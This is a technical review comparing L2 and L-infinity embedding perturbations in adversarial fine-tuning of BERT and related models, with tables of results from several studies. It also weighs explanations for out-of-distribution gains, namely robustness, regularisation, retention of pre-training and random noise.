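Starting from zero, three fixed-length steps of 0.1 move the L2 perturbation at most 0.3, while the L-infinity steps reach their limit. With FreeLB's random start, the L2 perturbation would typically be about 0.65 long and could reach 0.88, but only 0.3 of that would come from the adversarial steps.

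The table compares the L2 sizes of the two perturbations, assuming a zero start and L2 steps of fixed length.

| Tokens in the text | L-infinity, whole text | L-infinity, each word | L2, whole text | L2, each word if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.14 | 0.028 | 0.30 | 0.060 |
| 128 | 0.31 | 0.028 | 0.30 | 0.027 |
| 512 | 0.63 | 0.028 | 0.30 | 0.013 |

The L2 and L-infinity perturbations to the embeddings have the same total size for texts of about 117 tokens. The L2 perturbation is larger for shorter texts, such as the review excerpts in SST-2, and the L-infinity perturbation is larger for long IMDb reviews.

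These sizes would be different if Yi and colleagues used raw gradients for text, as in their printed algorithm, which also doesn't specify the starting perturbation. With raw gradients, three L2 steps would reach the radius only if the gradient had a norm of about 3.3 or more. They mention the sign step for L-infinity only for images, but presumably used it for text too, since multiplying a raw gradient by 0.0005 would normally produce a negligible change. The experiment may therefore compare two step sizes as much as two norms.

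### The text results by norm

The average change in OOD score relative to standard fine-tuning depends heavily on one pair of sources, Headlines to MSRpar, which had an unusually low baseline.

| Pairs included | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | +1.13 | +1.46 |
| All except Headlines to MSRpar | +0.94 | +0.87 |
| The four sentiment and entailment pairs | +1.58 | +1.50 |
| The similarity pairs except Headlines to MSRpar | +0.10 | +0.03 |

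The averages in the first two rows mix accuracies with correlations, and a point of accuracy isn't equivalent to a point of correlation. The last two rows separate the two measures, and in each row the scores for L2 and L-infinity are within 0.1 of each other.

The two versions also won equally often, with three wins each. The L2 version did best on both sentiment pairs and from Images to MSRvid, while the L-infinity version did best on Letters and between Headlines and MSRpar in both directions. They tied on Face-to-face, and standard fine-tuning won from MSRvid to Images. Some of the wins were by only a few examples. When trained on IMDb and tested on SST-2, the L2 model probably got four more of the 872 reviews right than the L-infinity model. On Letters, the L-infinity model led by about six examples.

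If the total size of the perturbation mattered most, the L-infinity version should have done relatively better when trained on long texts. If anything, the sentiment results suggest the opposite, since the L2 version led by 0.18 points after training on the short SST-2 reviews and by 0.46 after training on the longer IMDb reviews. Differences of a few texts are also too small to test whether L2 training makes BERT rely more on spurious features than L-infinity training does, as the linear analysis by Moayeri and colleagues would suggest.

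The in-distribution scores on the similarity task suggest that the L2 perturbations were weaker than the table of sizes implies. L-infinity training lowered the scores on Images, MSRvid and Headlines by 1.8 to 2.0 points, while L2 training lowered them by only 0.6 to 1.1. Yet for a pair of captions with about 25 tokens in total, three L2 steps of 0.1 should raise the loss at least twice as much as an L-infinity perturbation of 0.001. Using raw gradients for the L2 steps could explain the discrepancy. Once BERT has almost memorised the training ratings, the gradient of the squared error is close to zero, so steps proportional to it nearly vanish, while L-infinity steps keep their full length because they use only the gradient's sign.

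### The image results

Yi and colleagues also compared the norms on images, where the differences are larger. They trained a ResNet34, a common image classifier, on clean images and tested it on CIFAR10-C and ImageNet-C, which are versions of the CIFAR10 and ImageNet test sets with 15 kinds of corruption. The CIFAR10-C scores are for the strongest level of corruption, and the ImageNet-C scores are averages over five levels.

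| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR10-C | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.82 | 57.75 | 74.01 | 14.97 |
| L2 | 94.93 | 71.00 | 73.66 | 36.26 |
| L-infinity | 93.48 | 73.78 | 68.36 | 33.38 |

Both norms improved accuracy on corrupted images by 13 to 21 points, but L-infinity was better on CIFAR10-C and L2 was better on ImageNet-C. About four-fifths of L-infinity's lead on CIFAR10-C came from the three types of random noise. L2's lead on ImageNet-C came from fog (36.5 against 11.2) and altered contrast (31.7 against 12.3). Averaged over the other 13 corruptions, the two norms were almost equal, at 36.6 for L2 and 36.7 for L-infinity.

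The perturbation strengths were not matched here either. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 coordinates, so the L-infinity radius of 2/255 allows an L2 size of up to 0.43, which is 2.6 times the L2 radius of 0.17. For an ImageNet picture of the usual 224 by 224 pixels, the same L-infinity radius allows an L2 size of up to 3.0, which is 12 times the L2 radius of 0.25. The stronger perturbation may be why L-infinity training lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by 5.7 points, while L2 training lowered it by only 0.4. Training with a smaller L-infinity radius might have given better results on ImageNet-C.

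They also fine-tuned on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. L-infinity fine-tuning gave better results on CIFAR10-C than L2 fine-tuning whether the model had no pretraining, standard pretraining or either kind of adversarial pretraining. After standard pretraining, for example, L-infinity averaged 73.9 and L2 averaged 71.9. The L-infinity advantage is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but these results don't separate the effect of the norm from that of the radius.

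### The effect of the radius

Yi and colleagues varied the radius on CIFAR-10, using 13 L2 values from 0.003 to 10.7 and nine L-infinity values from 0.0002 to 0.06. Under both norms, accuracy on corrupted images first rose with the radius and then fell. Their explanation is that a larger radius makes the model more input-robust but eventually lowers its accuracy on clean images, and accuracy on shifted data depends on both. Each inner step was a quarter of the radius. Eight steps of fixed length could therefore cover twice the radius, so the stated radius controlled the actual size of the perturbation, which it probably did not do in the L2 version for text.

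*On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) gives further evidence that the radius matters, from tests of another network, ResNet-18, trained at several L-infinity radii. With a well-chosen radius, adversarial training was a strong baseline on corrupted pictures, even though these are usually very far from the clean ones in L2 and L-infinity distance. A model may therefore benefit on inputs well outside the radius used in training, but choosing the wrong radius can hide the benefit.

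Yi and colleagues do not report such a series for text, so it is unclear whether either radius was near its best value. If accuracy on text also rises and then falls as the radius grows, one norm could score worse than the other simply because its radius was too small or too large.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tuned the perturbation radius for text, but only under an L2 limit. One of their models was a BERT-base retriever, which finds passages relevant to a search query. They chose the radius that gave the lowest loss on held-out training data. Compared with training without perturbations, this radius lowered the held-out loss from 0.879 to 0.860 and raised the average search score from 57.0 to 58.1 over 12 tests, more than half of them on collections absent from the training data. Radii half as large, or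 at least twice as large, also lowered the held-out loss, but by less. A fairly wide range of L2 radii was therefore useful in their setting.

### Separate limits for each word

With BERT, choosing between L2 and L-infinity affects both how the permitted movement is divided among the words and how far each embedding can move in different directions. An L-infinity limit gives every word the same maximum, while an L2 limit on the whole text lets important words move more. A separate L2 limit on each word would also give every word the same maximum, but would let its embedding move equally far in every direction.

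*InfoBERT* (2020) defines adversarial texts by letting each word's embedding move by at most ε in the L2 norm, so a text of *n* words may move by up to ε√*n* in total. This total grows with text length at the same rate as under L-infinity. In one check of their trained models, Zhu and colleagues set the radius for each text to 1% of the L2 norm of its embeddings, which also grows roughly with the square root of the length.

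Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, put separate limits for words into training. Their method, token-aware virtual adversarial training, builds on FreeLB but adds a second perturbation. For this one, it divides the gradient of each word by that word's own gradient norm and moves every word by the same step. It then multiplies each word's perturbation by

$$n_i=\frac{\|\eta_i\|_2}{\max_j\|\eta_j\|_2}$$

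where η*ᵢ* is the perturbation of word *i* before the step. If three words have perturbations of length 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, the factors are 1, 0.5 and 0.2. Finally, the program projects the result onto an L2 ball for the whole text, so the words still share an overall limit. The method also stores the last perturbation of every vocabulary item and uses it as the starting point when the same item next appears.

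Li and Qiu wanted to let words with larger gradients move further, and they describe the usual whole-text limit as insensitive to differences between words. That description seems mistaken for the L2 step, which moves each word in proportion to its gradient. Their own formula removes this information by dividing by each word's gradient norm. The factor *nᵢ* depends on the length of earlier perturbations, so it favours words whose gradients keep pointing in the same direction, rather than words with large gradients.

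Their method nonetheless scored higher than FreeLB on small tasks. They tested the two additions separately on the development sets, measuring accuracy on RTE (entailment) and MRPC (paraphrase) and a correlation coefficient on CoLA (grammaticality).

| Version | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 63.5 | 84.1 | 54.7 |
| Neither addition | 70.0 | 86.0 | 57.5 |
| Stored perturbations only | 72.5 | 87.0 | 59.5 |
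| Limits for each word only | 73.0 | 87.5 | 60.3 |
| Both | 74.0 | 88.0 | 62.0 |

Limiting the perturbation for each word added 1.0 to 3.0 points, depending on the task and on whether the method also stored perturbations. RTE has only 277 development examples, so its 3.0-point gain is about eight examples. The new method's advantage over FreeLB shrank on the hidden GLUE test labels, from 4.0 points to 0.9 on RTE and from 3.1 to 1.4 on CoLA. On the similarity task STS-B, it scored 0.9 points below FreeLB.

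Another of their experiments casts doubt on whether the limits themselves matter much. They added the stored perturbations from a finished RTE model to BERT's embedding table and then ran standard fine-tuning on RTE. Accuracy was 72.0, compared with 63.5 with the original table. Even perturbations stored during training on MRPC and CoLA raised it to 69.0 and 70.0 respectively. Shifting the embeddings once, with no limits or inner steps during the final training, therefore gave most of the improvement.

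MNLI offers a small test of transfer because its hidden test labels include genres absent from training. On those genres, Li and Qiu's method scored 84.7 and FreeLB scored 84.6. On familiar genres, Li and Qiu's method scored 85.2 and FreeLB scored 85.7. Separate perturbation limits for words therefore brought no visible benefit for transfer in the only test with scores for both methods.

### A direct comparison on text

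Cohen and colleagues compared norms directly in 2026, using 1,000 training examples from Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 types. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights fixed and trains small additions to them. They took a single inner step the full length of the radius and tried seven radii for each norm. One of their results matches the figure they report elsewhere for BERT-base, whose accuracy without perturbations was 66.4%.

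| Radius | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.4 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 70.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 70.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | 68.3 | 4.4 |
| 0.001 | 67.8 | 63.0 |
| 0.0001 | 66.9 | 72.9 |
| 0.00001 | 67.4 | 67.4 |

L-infinity had the highest score, 72.9%, but only at one radius. At ten times that radius, the value used in the 2021 experiment, accuracy fell below the level without perturbations, and at a hundred times it was close to guessing. L2 gained less but scored 70.2% at radii of both 0.1 and 1, so it was much less sensitive to the radius. The best L-infinity result is 2.6 points above the best L2 result, with reported spreads of 1.2 and 2.2 points. This gap may also depend on which radii were tested, since values a factor of ten apart could easily miss the best one for L2.

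The sizes of the perturbations do not explain these results. For a question of 25 tokens, the best L-infinity radius permits an L2 size of only 0.014, and L2 perturbations of about that size gave 68 to 70% accuracy. At a radius of 0.001, the L-infinity perturbation had an L2 size of 0.14 and lowered accuracy, while L2 radii on either side of that size raised it. For small perturbations, a step along the gradient should raise the loss at least as much as a sign step of the same L2 size, so one would expect the L2 version to have the stronger effect. The printed L2 rule divides by the gradient norm of a whole batch, which would shrink each text's perturbation, but only about sixfold in a batch of 32. Since L-infinity was more disruptive here even with normalised gradients, raw gradients are not the only possible explanation for the larger drop in similarity scores in the 2021 experiment.

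Cohen and colleagues also give a geometric reason to prefer L-infinity. They compared the embeddings of clean sentences with those of versions containing typing errors, missing words and other noise. The differences were small, roughly symmetric around zero and spread over many coordinates, as in an L-infinity ball. This supports spreading a perturbation evenly over the coordinates of an embedding, but not over the words of a text, because replacing one word changes many coordinates of a single embedding by a lot and may leave the other words unchanged.

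Their comparison is only partial evidence about unfamiliar text, because they measured accuracy on the training source and used L-infinity by default in their other experiments. Adversarial training also helped LoRA much more than full fine-tuning, which is what Yi and colleagues used. With DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, and a small part of Banking77, it added 23.6 points to accuracy under LoRA but only 1.3 under full fine-tuning. The choice of norm may therefore matter less for full fine-tuning.

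### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The L2 and L-infinity versions should use the same starting perturbation, number of inner steps and rule for combining weight gradients. Each step should be a fixed fraction of the radius, large enough to reach the edge of the ball.

Matching the strength of the two perturbations is harder. Researchers could give both the same L2 size by setting the L2 radius for each text to 0.001 × √*d*, but the L2 version would then usually raise the loss more. They could instead adjust the radii until both perturbations raise the loss on the training texts by the same average amount, although the two amounts may diverge as the models train. The simplest solution is to try the same number of radii for each norm, at equally fine spacing, and compare the best results.

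The best radius must be chosen on a different source from the one used for the final comparison. Held-out text from the training source meets this requirement, but the radius that works best on familiar text may be too small for a new genre. It would be better to use a third source. For example, one could train a model on Telephone, choose the radius on Face-to-face and compare the norms on Letters.

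A third version, with an L2 limit of 0.028 on each word, would help to identify the cause of any difference. It allows the same maximum L2 size, for each word and for the whole text, as an L-infinity limit of 0.001, so a difference in results between these two would come from the shape of the allowed region within each embedding. Comparing the per-word L2 limit with a whole-text L2 limit of the same total size would show whether it helps to concentrate the perturbation on a few words.

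## The view that the gain is regularisation or better retention of pre-training

Yi and colleagues attribute better OOD scores to input-robustness, whichever norm limits the perturbation. The researchers who developed adversarial fine-tuning for language models mostly attributed its benefits to regularisation or better retention of pre-training. A model as large as BERT can fit a few thousand labelled examples in many ways, some of which damage what it learned in pre-training. Perturbing the embeddings makes the model less likely to settle on some of these solutions. On this view, resistance to a worst-case perturbation is incidental, and another constraint that discouraged similar solutions would work as well.

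Jiang and colleagues argue that a model has less capacity to overfit if its output barely changes near each training text. This smoothness should help on familiar and unfamiliar text alike. Aghajanyan and colleagues argue that standard fine-tuning causes "representational collapse", in which the model's vectors lose information that the current task doesn't need but other tasks would. Retaining that information might matter more on unfamiliar text, where the fine-tuning data is a poorer guide.

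### A small perturbation acts as a gradient penalty

The smoothness version follows from a short calculation. If *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to a text's embeddings, then for a small perturbation δ

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+g\cdot\delta$$

Under an L2 limit, the product *g*·δ is largest when δ points along the gradient and has length ε, which gives ε times the length of *g*. Under an L-infinity limit, each coordinate can add at most ε|*gᵢ*|, and all of them can do so at once. Therefore

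$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\epsilon\|g\|_2\qquad\quad\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$$

Adversarial fine-tuning with a small radius ε is approximately standard fine-tuning plus a penalty on the gradient. Under an L2 limit, the penalty is ε times the gradient's length. Under an L-infinity limit, it is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates. Gradients of (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have an L2 penalty of 5ε, but their L-infinity penalties are 5ε and 7ε. An L-infinity limit therefore favours models that depend on fewer coordinates.

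This penalty falls mostly on texts about which the model is unsure or wrong, unlike a uniform constraint such as shrinking all the weights. In a two-label task, the gradient of the loss is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's probability for the correct label. If the model's score is equally sensitive to changes in two texts, the penalty on one with *p* = 0.99 is a tenth of the penalty on one with *p* = 0.90.

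*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) reports that networks trained with the gradient penalty closely matched adversarially trained ones, even when the adversarial training used several inner steps.

### What adversarial fine-tuning preserves in BERT

The most detailed evidence for retention comes from *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?* (Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang, 2021). They fine-tuned BERT-base on four classification tasks for 6,000 updates each, then compared the fine-tuned models with the original BERT. Adversarial fine-tuning used 20 inner steps under an L2 limit, with a radius between 0.1 and 0.4.

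The first test compared each fine-tuned model's guesses for hidden words in held-out texts with those of the original pre-trained model, hiding one word at a time. The guesses moved further from the original model's as fine-tuning went on, but on all four tasks they moved less under adversarial training with 20 inner steps than under standard fine-tuning. The adversarial loss does not directly reward staying close to the original model.

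They also tested grammar. One test used pairs of sentences that differ in a single word, such as a pronoun that does or doesn't agree with its noun, and checked whether the model preferred the correct word. In another, they froze the model and trained a linear classifier on its last-layer vectors to predict which word each word in a sentence depends on (dependency parsing). Finally, they shuffled the words of the held-out texts and measured classification accuracy again. Each cell of the table gives the figure for standard fine-tuning first, then the figure for adversarial fine-tuning.

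| Fine-tuned on | Accuracy | Accuracy, shuffled | Pronoun agreement | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original BERT) | – | – | 95.3 | 79.3 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 99.4 / 99.3 | 94.6 / 94.0 | 95.1 / 93.5 | 74.9 / 76.4 |
| SUBJ (subjective or objective) | 96.8 / 96.5 | 81.2 / 72.6 | 73.7 / 89.4 | 72.7 / 74.8 |
| AG News (news topics) | 94.3 / 93.7 | 90.2 / 88.6 | 65.0 / 90.7 | 69.7 / 74.0 |
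| MR (film-review snippets) | 87.1 / 86.9 | 71.3 / 68.6 | 69.5 / 90.0 | 66.6 / 74.2 |

Standard fine-tuning on MR lowered parsing accuracy by 12.7 points and adversarial fine-tuning lowered it by 5.1, so the perturbations prevented about 60% of the loss. On SUBJ and DBpedia they prevented about a third. The abstract's advantages of "up to 38%" on pronoun agreement and 11% on parsing are relative gains, which correspond to about 26 and 8 points.

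Ebrahimi and colleagues think that standard fine-tuning lets a few words dominate the representation of a sentence. In a standard sentiment model, a single word such as "stunning" could be the main influence on every other word's vector, while in adversarially trained models influence was spread over more levels, like a grammatical tree. They also replaced the vectors at one layer with a much simpler approximation. The standard models lost less accuracy than the adversarially trained ones, which suggests that their vectors held less information.

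These results show better retention of pre-training, but not that it improves performance. In-distribution accuracy was slightly lower with 20 inner steps on all four tasks, and Ebrahimi and colleagues didn't test on data from another source. They trained each model only once. They also chose the radius by its score on the dataset that includes the pronoun test, which inflates the pronoun results but not the parsing results. They take the larger drop on shuffled text as a sign that the model uses word order, but it could also mean that the adversarially fine-tuned models handle unfamiliar text worse.

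### When adversarial fine-tuning forgets

In *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) concluded the opposite, that adversarial fine-tuning makes forgetting worse. They wanted to protect models against attackers who replace words with synonyms. During training, they replaced each word's embedding with a mixture of that embedding and those of its synonyms, and penalised changes in the model's output. On IMDb, this raised BERT's accuracy under one such attack from 38.1% to 74.8%, but lowered its accuracy on unmodified reviews from 93.1% to 74.6%. The model's weights moved steadily away from their pretrained values as training progressed, and ended up further away when Dong and colleagues put more emphasis on robustness.

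Their remedy, RIFT, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and adds a term to the fine-tuning objective. The term rewards the fine-tuned model when its features for a perturbed text can be used to pick out the frozen model's features for that text from those for other texts with the same label. Accuracy under attack rose from 74.8% to 77.2% on IMDb and from 75.7% to 77.5% on SNLI, an entailment dataset. Accuracy on unmodified IMDb reviews was 78.3%, but the size of the improvement is unclear because the paper reports the accuracy without the added term as 74.6% in one place and 78.1% in another. In fine-tuning without perturbations, the same kind of term raised RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDb by only about 0.3 points.

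The perturbations in Dong and colleagues' study are much larger than those in Ebrahimi and colleagues' study. Dong and colleagues estimate that an IMDb review has about 6¹⁰⁸ possible combinations of substitutions, which is equivalent to roughly 108 words with six options each. If each of those words moved by 0.77, the typical distance from a very common word to its nearest neighbours, the whole review would move by about 8. That is 20 times the largest radius that Ebrahimi and colleagues tried. Dong and colleagues also trained for longer, making 20 passes over IMDb, or about 15,600 updates, compared with 6,000 in Ebrahimi and colleagues' study.

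The two groups also measured different things. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured what the model could still do, while Dong and colleagues measured how far its weights had moved, which they call an imperfect proxy. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) draws a related distinction between forgetting the pretraining task and losing information from the representations. A model's weights can move far without either happening. But the drop of 15 to 19 points on ordinary reviews in Dong and colleagues' experiment suggests real damage.

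Small perturbations may therefore protect what BERT learned in pretraining, while large ones may change it. Kim, Mao and colleagues (2023) give this some support in *ROAST*. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on SST-2 with embedding perturbations, giving the adversarial loss more weight moved the model's internal features further from the pretrained ones. In the L2 version of the 2021 experiment, fixed-length steps would have added up to at most 0.3, within the range Ebrahimi and colleagues used. Better retention is a plausible explanation for the OOD gains, although ten passes over SST-2 take more updates than either study used.

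### Replacing the adversarial direction with random noise

If the benefit comes from withstanding the worst perturbation, random noise of the same length should help much less. If noise works equally well, the adversarial direction doesn't explain the gain. Miyato and colleagues found that noise improved their LSTM on IMDb about a sixth as much as adversarial perturbations did.

The test is harder to interpret than it looks, because a random step typically changes the loss by only 1/√*d* as much as a step of equal length along the gradient, where *d* is the number of coordinates. For a review of 25 tokens, *d* is 19,200, so a random step typically changes the loss by about 1/139 as much.

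A similar calculation applies to penalties on output changes, such as the one in SMART. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Posterior Differential Regularization with f-divergence for Improving Model Robustness*, show that for small perturbations these penalties depend on the square of the change in the output probabilities. With two labels, let *v* be the gradient of one label's probability and *C* a factor that depends on the model's confidence. For perturbations of length ε, the penalty is then approximately

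$$\text{worst direction: }\;C\,\epsilon^2\|v\|_2^2\qquad\qquad\text{random direction, on average: }\;\frac{C\,\epsilon^2\|v\|_2^2}{d}$$

Random noise therefore penalises the same quantity as adversarial training, but 19,200 times more weakly for the 25-token review. Noise may do worse only because it is too weak, but if it does as well, the penalty on *v* is very unlikely to explain the gain from either method.

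Aghajanyan and colleagues nevertheless built a method, R3F, on random noise. It minimises

$$L(x)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_S\big(f(x),\,f(x+z)\big)$$

where *z* is noise, *f* is the model's output and KL*ₛ* is the symmetrised divergence that SMART uses. They set the scale of the noise to 0.00001. (NEFTune, a later method for generative models, also relies on unoptimised noise.) The table gives RoBERTa-large's development scores on paraphrased questions (QQP), grammaticality (CoLA) and sentiment (SST-2).

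| Method | QQP | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 92.2 | 68.0 | 96.4 |
| Standard, with longer training and a corrected optimiser | 92.2 | 69.4 | 96.9 |
| FreeLB | 92.6 | 71.1 | 96.7 |
| SMART | 92.4 | 70.6 | 96.9 |
| R3F | 92.4 | 71.2 | 97.0 |

The R3F scores that appear to match those of the adversarial methods are the best of ten runs, while the FreeLB scores on CoLA and SST-2 are medians of five. R3F's medians were 70.6 on CoLA and 96.2 on SST-2, both slightly below FreeLB's, and its SST-2 median was also below that of standard fine-tuning. Noise therefore gave most of FreeLB's gain on CoLA and no reliable gain on SST-2.

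R3F, which uses no adversary, also preserved information. Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, froze it and trained a linear layer for each of six other tasks. Standard fine-tuning gave the worst results on every task. The best came from R3F or a variant that also limits how sharply the classification layer's output can change, and both the best results and the comparison with SMART favoured these methods. Their only test of transfer was across languages, using a multilingual model fine-tuned on English entailment examples and tested in 15 languages. R3F raised the average from 80.9% to 81.2%. It gained the same 0.3 points in English, so it had no extra benefit in languages other than the one used for fine-tuning.

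Dropout may explain why noise as small as 0.00001 has any effect. If the clean and noisy passes drop different units, their outputs differ even without noise, and the penalty mostly discourages differences caused by dropout. The same could be true of SMART, whose radius is equally small. Comparing R3F with SMART would then be weak evidence on whether the direction of the perturbation matters.

### Random and adversarial noise on unfamiliar text

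Cheng and colleagues came closest to a direct test on OOD text. They fine-tuned BERT-base with a penalty on output changes and compared random noise with adversarial perturbations found by an inner search. They scaled the noise to a length of 0.001 for each token. They also tried penalising the sensitivity of the outputs directly, without noise ("Jacobian penalty"). The rows for random and adversarial noise are averages over the three divergences they used to compare outputs.

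| Training | SST-2 | → IMDb | SQuAD 2.0 | → BioASQ | MNLI | → HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.3 | 87.7 | 76.5 | 57.1 | 84.5 | 58.4 |
| Jacobian penalty | 92.0 | 87.4 | 74.2 | 60.8 | 84.5 | 62.6 |
| Random noise | 93.2 | 88.6 | 77.6 | 59.2 | 85.1 | 60.5 |
| Adversarial | 93.3 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 60.9 | 85.5 | 65.2 |

Yi and colleagues found their firmest gain in the transfer from SST-2 to IMDb. In this study, random and adversarial noise scored almost equally on SST-2, but on IMDb random noise scored 1.1 points higher, and adversarial noise did no better than standard fine-tuning. With 25,000 test reviews, sampling error cannot easily explain the difference, though random seeds could. Yi and colleagues used a worst-case label loss, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that the gain depends on the form of the objective.

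BioASQ contains questions about biomedical articles, while SQuAD uses Wikipedia. Adversarial noise beat random noise by 1.7 points on BioASQ, but also by 1.6 points on SQuAD, so it may just have made the model better overall. The Jacobian penalty raised the BioASQ score almost as much while lowering the SQuAD score, which looks more like a benefit specific to transfer.

On HANS, which tests whether models rely on shortcuts in entailment, adversarial noise led by 4.7 points, compared with only 0.4 points on MNLI. This is the study's best evidence that the direction of the noise matters. However, McCoy and colleagues' otherwise identical models varied widely on HANS, so a few runs of each method could produce such a lead by chance.

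### Comparisons with data augmentation and direct retention

In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) compared embedding perturbations with two ways of changing the text itself, ordinary augmentation (such as translating a review into another language and back) and adversarial word substitution. They fine-tuned BERT on IMDb or MR and tested it on Yelp, which contains reviews of businesses. The last two columns give the average success rate of four word-substitution attacks, so lower is better.

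| Training | IMDb | IMDb → Yelp | MR | MR → Yelp | Attacks, IMDb | Attacks, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.5 | 91.2 | 85.3 | 87.1 | 63.8 | 62.0 |
| Back-translation | 93.4 | 91.5 | 85.0 | 87.8 | 41.6 | 56.5 |
| Word substitution (A2T) | 92.6 | 90.0 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 59.5 | 56.1 |
| Embeddings, output penalty | 93.2 | 92.1 | 86.5 | 81.8 | 71.4 | 61.5 |
| Embeddings, label loss | 93.8 | 92.1 | 86.6 | 88.2 | 66.2 | 60.5 |

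Embedding perturbation with a label loss gave the best accuracy on Yelp from both sources, but the model was about as easy to fool with substituted words as standard BERT. Training on substituted words made models harder to fool but less accurate on Yelp. Robustness to changes of wording therefore did not accompany better transfer. The theory of Yi and colleagues concerns a small ball around the embeddings, so these results don't refute it, but they make it harder to argue that stability inside that ball extends to real changes of wording.

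Smoothness alone doesn't explain the results well either. The output penalty raised accuracy on MR by 1.2 points but lowered it on Yelp by 5.3. The label loss raised accuracy about as much on MR (1.3 points) as on Yelp (1.1), as one would expect from ordinary regularisation. But training on IMDb helped more on Yelp than on IMDb. Altinisik and colleagues did not test random noise or report the spread between runs.

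If the gain comes from better retention of pre-training, a direct penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights should help too. Kim and colleagues included such a penalty in a comparison of RoBERTa-large models trained on SST-2 or MNLI, with three seeds each. The table shows average accuracy on five other sentiment datasets and seven other entailment datasets, with the standard deviation in brackets.

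| Method | Other sentiment data | Other entailment data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 91.8 (0.1) | 64.3 (0.6) |
| FreeLB | 91.9 (0.4) | 64.9 (0.1) |
| SMART | 91.5 (0.3) | 63.3 (0.1) |
| R3F | 91.8 (0.1) | 63.5 (0.3) |
| R-Drop (different dropout masks, no added noise) | 91.8 (0.2) | 62.7 (0.1) |
| RIFT | 89.6 (0.3) | 62.3 (0.4) |
| Penalty on leaving the pretrained weights | 92.2 (0.3) | 65.0 (0.6) |

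The weight penalty has the highest score in both columns, by a margin too small to be conclusive. The three methods that mainly penalise output changes (SMART, R3F and R-Drop) did not improve sentiment scores and lowered entailment scores by 0.8 to 1.6 points. These results favour retention over smoothness. RIFT did worst despite its retention term, perhaps because its adversarial training is strong enough to do more harm than the term can offset. Kim and colleagues' own method, which perturbs embeddings and updates only the most task-relevant weights, scored higher than any of these on sentiment (92.4) but slightly below standard fine-tuning on entailment (64.0).

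### Whether regularisation and robustness are rivals

A defender of Yi and colleagues can reply that regularisation and robustness are the same thing here. To first order, the penalty ε‖*g*‖ is the amount by which the worst permitted perturbation raises the loss, so a model with a small penalty is input-robust by definition. Other regularisers may work because they lower the same quantity. *Explaining f-Divergence-Based Regularization via Local Curvature and Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) similarly relates penalties on output changes to both the training landscape and robustness. The retention explanation is also compatible with this reply if, as Yi and colleagues suggest, the pretrained model is already fairly robust.

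The reply is sound for small radii, but it weakens the original claim. If every good regulariser makes a model robust to changes in its input, robustness may accompany better transfer without causing it. The theory needs a prediction that doesn't also follow from ordinary regularisation, such as the conjecture that, of two models equally accurate on familiar text, the more robust one transfers better.

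### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test this view by fine-tuning BERT on SST-2 with a penalty on output changes under either random or adversarial perturbations of length 0.3, then testing it on IMDb. They would adjust the weight of each penalty until the models had equal scores on held-out SST-2 text. All passes for a text would share one dropout mask.

A further version of the experiment should match the random noise and the adversarial perturbation by the strength of their penalties rather than by length. The easier way is to shrink the adversarial perturbation from 0.3 to about 0.002, where its penalty is about as strong as that of random noise of length 0.3. Making the noise 139 times longer instead would move each word in a 25-token review by about 8, several times the length of a BERT embedding, and destroy the text. If the shrunken adversarial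 perturbation and the random noise give the same OOD score, and the adversarial perturbation of length 0.3 does better, then the strength of the penalty matters rather than how the direction is found. If all three give the same score, smoothness is probably not the cause.

Researchers could test the retention explanation by adding a model trained with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. For every model, they would measure the worst-case rise in loss and how far its predictions for masked words have drifted from BERT's original ones, then check which measure better predicts the IMDb score. They would need at least five seeds per method and a second task, such as Telephone to Letters, to distinguish a one-point difference from chance.

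## The view that there is no dependable gain on harder shifts

A sceptic can accept the gains reported so far and still doubt that adversarial fine-tuning makes BERT transfer better, because most of the shifts were mild. For example, critics and ordinary viewers use different words to write about films, but they mean the same thing by a favourable review. Results become erratic when the test data differs more from the training data. FreeLB usually raises the average over several test sets by about a point or less, and losses on individual test sets are common.

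### How BOSS selected harder shifts

*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced BOSS, a collection of twenty datasets for testing models on unfamiliar text. They built it because they thought earlier studies had used shifts that were too easy. In their tests, T5-large, a model that writes its answers as text, scored 89.4% on the entailment dataset MNLI after fine-tuning on it, and 87.3% on SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions. After fine-tuning on SQuAD, it scored 93.1 on SQuAD and 89.0 on a test set with similar questions about news, Reddit posts and product reviews. Drops of two to four points leave little room for a better training method to help. Yuan and colleagues also left out MNLI's unfamiliar genres because they were too similar to the familiar ones, and the entailment pairs of Yi and colleagues lie entirely within MNLI.

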